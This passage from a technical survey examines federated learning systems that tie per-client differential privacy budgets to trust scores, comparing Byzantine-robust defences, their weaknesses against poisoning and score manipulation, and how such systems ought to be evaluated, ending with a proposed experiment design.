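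*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* aims for stricter privacy by performing nearest-neighbour mixing without revealing anyone's update or nearest neighbours to the server or a limited number of colluding clients. The method also needs differential privacy, because hiding the updates does not make the finished model private.

The costs depend on the operation:

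- **Splitting updates.** In DP2Guard, each client uploads two vectors instead of one. The servers' comparison work grows with at least the square of the number of clients.
- **Encrypted filtering.** Adding encrypted numbers is cheap, but Allouah and colleagues note that medians and nearest neighbours require much more computation.
- **Shared seeds.** CAFCOR needs one seed per pair of clients, which is 4,950 for 100 clients. This happens once, before training, but would be impractical for millions of phones.
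- **Proofs.** A client could prove that it clipped its update and added the right noise, which would stop the lengthening attack. Allouah and colleagues describe an existing system that combines such proofs with secure aggregation as computationally intensive. A limited search found no measured cost for proving the noise in neural-network training.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* notes that a system remains vulnerable to backdoors in the training data even if clients prove their model's accuracy.

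### Unequal budgets and adaptive attackers

None of these defences was tested with unequal privacy budgets. Each also relies on an assumption, which an attacker who knows the defence could try to break.

| Defence | Privacy noise in the tests | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Equal for all clients | Malicious updates lie farther from their neighbours than honest ones |
| Mixing and R2CFL | None listed | An attacker cannot stay close enough to the others to pass the filter |
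| FLARE | Equal, amount not listed | Malicious updates differ statistically from honest ones |
| Robust-DPFL | Equal for all clients | The coordinates of a poisoned update do not average to zero |
| CAFCOR | Equal for all clients | There are at most f attackers, and their push stands out from honest variation |
| DP2Guard | None | The largest group of similar clients is honest |

Methods designed for unequal budgets have the opposite weakness, because they favour clients that appear to add little noise. Robust-HDP, for example, could give most of the weight to an attacker that added no noise. Under the selection method of Xu and colleagues, an attacker could get chosen more often by reporting a loose budget and a large dataset.

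## How these systems are tested

The claims made for systems that combine personal privacy budgets with trust scores cover privacy, robustness, the integrity of the scores and fairness to honest clients. Each claim needs its own measurement, because a good result on one is little evidence for the others.

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Each contributor's ε and δ for the whole run, and membership inference results for each budget group | The ε each contributor accepted, and random guessing |
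| Robustness | Accuracy under attack and attack success rate | The same system without an attack |
| Score integrity | Changes in the attacker's and victim's ranks, and in the budgets that follow | The same clients behaving honestly |
| Fairness | How often the server wrongly marks honest clients as malicious, by budget and type of data | Honest clients with ordinary data and typical budgets |

### Privacy over the whole run

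An ε is informative only if it covers the whole run. In their poisoning tests on MNIST, Wang and colleagues used ε = 13 for local DP-SGD and ε = 0.75 for LDP-FL, but these figures are not comparable because the 13 is a total for 100 rounds, whereas LDP-FL applies its ε each time it randomises a parameter. Under simple composition, 50 rounds at 0.75 add up to 37.5 for a single parameter, and a model has many parameters. LDP-FL adds a shuffling step to offset this growth, but the 0.75 does not show how much it helps. On CIFAR-10, the total for local DP-SGD was 85, which is practically no privacy guarantee.

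An audit measures how much information about its training data a model leaks in practice by attacking the trained model. Kaiser and colleagues used a membership inference attack called LiRA. They trained 512 models on random halves of the data, with the same mix of strict and lax privacy budgets in each half, and reported the results separately for each budget group.

An average over all contributors can hide the greater risk to some of them. In one round of DPxFin with σ = 1, an attacker's greatest possible advantage is 38 percentage points against a bank in the bottom tier and 99 against one in the top tier. The average over ten banks is 62.

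If an attack fails in an audit, a stronger one might still succeed. Kaiser and colleagues also note that LiRA cannot measure a single record's risk precisely. To get more precise results for chosen records, they trained 64 models for each record and privacy budget setting, varying only whether the training data included that record. Doing the same for 20 clients in a federation, at one budget setting each, would take 1,280 full training runs.

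### Damage to the model

Researchers need to report both accuracy and attack success rate, because a good backdoor barely affects accuracy. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) report both, along with the trust scores. They started from a model already trained to recognise sketches and had ten clients with non-IID data train its last layer further. Under plain averaging, a backdoor planted by 30% of the clients succeeded 21.9% of the time, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

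FLTrust cut the attack's success rate to 1.8% without a measurable loss of accuracy. It gave honest clients trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious clients scores of 0.16 to 0.29. These scores show that it reduced the attackers' influence without excluding any of them, which the success rate alone would not have revealed.

About 80% of the images that Perifanis and Pavlidis used to measure accuracy had also been in the starting model's training data. They disclose this, and comparisons between their runs are still valid, but the accuracy of about 97.6% is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new sketches. When a server scores clients on a validation set, researchers should measure accuracy on separate data, in case clients have fitted their updates to that set.

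Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that an attack's success in the final round is not enough evidence of a threat, so they also measure how stable the attack is over time and how much it reduces accuracy. Under more practical conditions, several attacks that had looked consistently strong lost their effect or clearly damaged the model. Results over time are especially important for reputation systems, where an attacker may behave well for many rounds before attacking.

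### From ranks to budgets

To test whether a client can manipulate its score, researchers need to run the same training with and without the manipulation. Pejo and colleagues paired each attack with an honest baseline and repeated their experiments ten times. Repetition matters because contribution scores vary greatly between runs.

When a client's score determines its noise, a change in rank can change the noise a lot or not at all. In DPxFin with ten banks, a bank that climbs from tenth to sixth place keeps the same noise, but climbing from fourth to third cuts its noise factor from 0.5 to 0.2, which raises its ε for a single round from 10 to 33 at σ = 1. A test therefore has to measure how each change in rank affects the client's total ε.

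### When the server wrongly marks honest clients

The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that the server marks as malicious. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, 14 of the 20 clients were honest, and several filters had a false positive rate of about 0.25 under backdoor attacks. At that rate, a filter marks about 3.5 honest clients as malicious per round on average.

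The consequences depend on whether the filter's mistakes fall on different clients each round. Suppose every client starts with a reputation of 0.5, and the server updates it with an exponential average (γ = 0.9), scoring a round 0 if the filter marks the client and 1 if it doesn't. In the uneven case below, the filter marks the same three honest clients every round and a fourth every second round.

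| After 20 rounds | Mistakes spread evenly | Mistakes on the same clients |
|---|---|---|
| Reputations of the 14 honest clients | Mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 | Ten at 0.94, one near 0.5, three at 0.06 |
| Average reputation | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The averages are the same, but in the uneven case three honest clients look like attackers. If DPxFin's tiers set the noise from these reputations, the ten unmarked clients fill the top half of the ranking. The other four honest clients fall in the bottom half with the six attackers and add five times as much noise as the top six clients. If reputation also sets the weights, the three lowest-rated honest clients each get about a fifteenth of an unmarked client's weight. Their extra noise also makes further marks more likely.

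The simulated reputations for R2CFL assume that mistakes are spread evenly across honest clients. A fairness test should instead count the marks against each honest client and compare the counts for clients with strict privacy budgets or unusual data to those for other honest clients.

The timing of the attack also affects the false positive rate. For Multi-Krum, the rate was 0.07 when the attack began at the start of training and 0.26 when it began in round 60. The R2CFL paper suggests that late attackers have more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum rejects a fixed number of clients, seven per round in this test. If six of the seven are attackers, it rejects one of the 14 honest clients, which gives a rate of 0.07. Before the attack begins, all seven rejected clients are behaving honestly, which would raise the overall rate. Researchers should therefore report the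 rates before and during an attack separately.

### What the main studies tested

Many studies create non-IID data by using a Dirichlet distribution to divide each class among the clients. Its parameter α controls how even the split is. At α = 0.5, clients hold very different mixes of classes, and at α = 500 their mixes are nearly the same.

| Study | Data | Clients | Attackers | Non-IID data | Unequal budgets | Attackers know the scoring rule | ε reported |
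|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanagavelu and colleagues (DPxFin) | Simulated bank transactions | 5, 10 or 15 | None | α = 1 | Yes, set by score | No attackers | No, only σ |
| *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (R2CFL) | Clothing, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 | Usually 20 | Usually 30% | α = 0.5 | No | No attack on the score | No |
| Wang and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 20 | Usually 10% | Usually α = 500 | No | They know the aggregation rule | Yes |
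| Pejo and colleagues (score attacks) | Census records, Fashion-MNIST | 5 | One | α = 1 | No privacy noise | Yes | No privacy noise |
| Xu and colleagues (ACE) | Three image datasets | Usually 10 | One | Yes | No privacy noise | Not needed | No privacy noise |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | Sketches | 10 | Up to 100% | Yes | No privacy noise | No | No privacy noise |
| Lange and colleagues | Handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 | 3,383 and 500 | None | Yes | Yes, set in advance | No attackers | Yes |
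| Kaiser and colleagues | Financial, image and medical data | None (central training) | One, who sets the budgets | Not applicable | Yes | They know how budgets affect sampling | Yes |

In Kaiser and colleagues' study, the attacker manipulates privacy budgets instead of data. None of these studies combines poisoning with unequal budgets, and the only one that sets budgets from a score includes no attackers.

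### Common weaknesses

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 defences against poisoning and found similar gaps. About 30% of the papers tested only on MNIST, where an attack may fail because the task is easy. Around half used IID data, and about 40% used only simple attacks, such as random updates or flipped labels. Only 4% reported results for individual clients, so most could not show whether a defence harmed some clients more than others.

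IID data can be reasonable for testing an attack. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) uses it because poisoning is hardest when clients have similar data. For the same reason, it is an easy test for a defence, and it cannot show whether a filter rejects honest clients with unusual data. The effect of uneven data also depends on the filter. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Multi-Krum, two malicious clients out of 20 could stop local DP-SGD from converging when α was 100 or less. With a trimmed mean, three malicious clients lowered accuracy by only about ten points at α = 1.

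Most of the studies in the table had 20 clients or fewer. Pejo and colleagues used five, arguing that collaborations between organisations are usually small and that most contribution scores approach zero in larger groups. Small groups are reasonable for hospitals, but the results may not apply to phones. Khan and colleagues also ran a test with 342,477 users of the website Stack Overflow, drawing 50 per round for 1,500 rounds. Each user took part about 0.2 times on average, so there would have been almost no history on which to base a reputation score. In this test, the poisoning attack had no effect even on plain averaging.

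Many experiments put a fixed number of attackers in every round, although a real server may choose clients at random. Chen and colleagues consider a server that draws ten of 100 clients each round. An adversary would have to control about 70 of them for at least four attackers to appear in 99% of rounds.

Another weakness of these tests is that most attackers follow a fixed strategy. Khan and colleagues recommend testing each defence against an attack designed for it. For a reputation system, the attacker would know how quickly scores rise and fall and plan its honest and malicious rounds accordingly.

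Some papers present resistance to data reconstruction as general robustness. Kanagavelu and colleagues do this with results from TabLeak, which doesn't test resistance to poisoned updates.

A reconstruction result needs a guessing baseline to be useful as evidence about privacy. Perifanis and Pavlidis tried to infer how many examples of each class the clients held. Their inferences from the combined update of five or ten clients were 75% correct, whereas assuming that all classes were equally common was 80% correct. Kanagavelu and colleagues give no guessing baseline for the 58.5% that TabLeak achieved against DPxFin.

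### An experiment for the whole chain

A small experiment could test whether poisoned data change a score, whether the score changes a privacy budget, and whether the new budget causes harm. It could use 20 clients, including four attackers, who all take part in every round. Four of the 16 honest clients would hold nearly all the examples of one rare class. Handwriting grouped by writer would suit the experiment because it is naturally non-IID.

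Each client would run DP-SGD in software that enforces the noise, so attackers could change their data but not ignore their privacy budgets. The server would use a plain average, so the score could affect the model only through the noise. The experiment would compare three ways of setting the noise, each with and without an attack.

| Condition | Noise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based budgets | The server ranks clients each round and assigns DPxFin's factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 | The system under test |
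| Budgets independent of scores | The server assigns the same factors at random before training | Tests whether choosing clients by score matters |
| Equal budgets | Every client uses a factor of 0.75, which gives the average the same total noise | Tests whether unequal budgets matter |

*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) sets budgets independently of trust in a more realistic way, basing them on how easily someone could re-identify a client's records. It reports smaller errors than with a fixed budget. But unusual clients may also be easier to re-identify, so random assignment is the cleaner control. Random assignment also tests fairness directly, because if the server ranks honest clients with a factor of 1.0 lower than those with 0.2, the cause must be the noise or chance.

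The experiment should include three kinds of attacker. One plants a backdoor from the start, and another behaves honestly for 20 rounds first. The third knows the scoring rule and poisons only as many records as it can while staying in the top tier. For every run, the researchers would record:

1. the number of poisoned records;
2. every client's rank in each round;
3. every client's noise factors and total ε;
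4. the attack success rate, overall accuracy and accuracy on the rare class;
5. membership inference results for honest clients, grouped by total ε.

The no-attack runs show how much of each result would have occurred without the attack. If the attack raised the backdoor's success rate from 2% to 30% with score-based budgets, but only from 2% to 22% with random ones, the score would account for the extra eight percentage points. If the attack did equally well in both conditions, manipulating the score would not have helped the attacker, even if it had raised the attacker's rank.

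An attack could improve or weaken honest clients' privacy. In the simple accounting used earlier for DPxFin, a client's privacy loss in each round is μ², which is 25 in the top tier, 4 in the middle and 1 at the bottom. If all four attackers are in the bottom tier, the honest clients' average loss is 10.75 per round. If the attackers reach the top tier, it falls to 4.75, because they push honest clients into the noisier tiers. A successful attack on the scores could therefore improve honest clients' privacy while making the model less accurate, so a test would have to measure both to show the full effect.

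Testing each of the three noise conditions with no attack and with each of the three attackers gives 12 combinations. Repeating each combination ten times would take 120 training runs. Auditing six honest clients in one combination, at 64 runs per client, would add 384 more.
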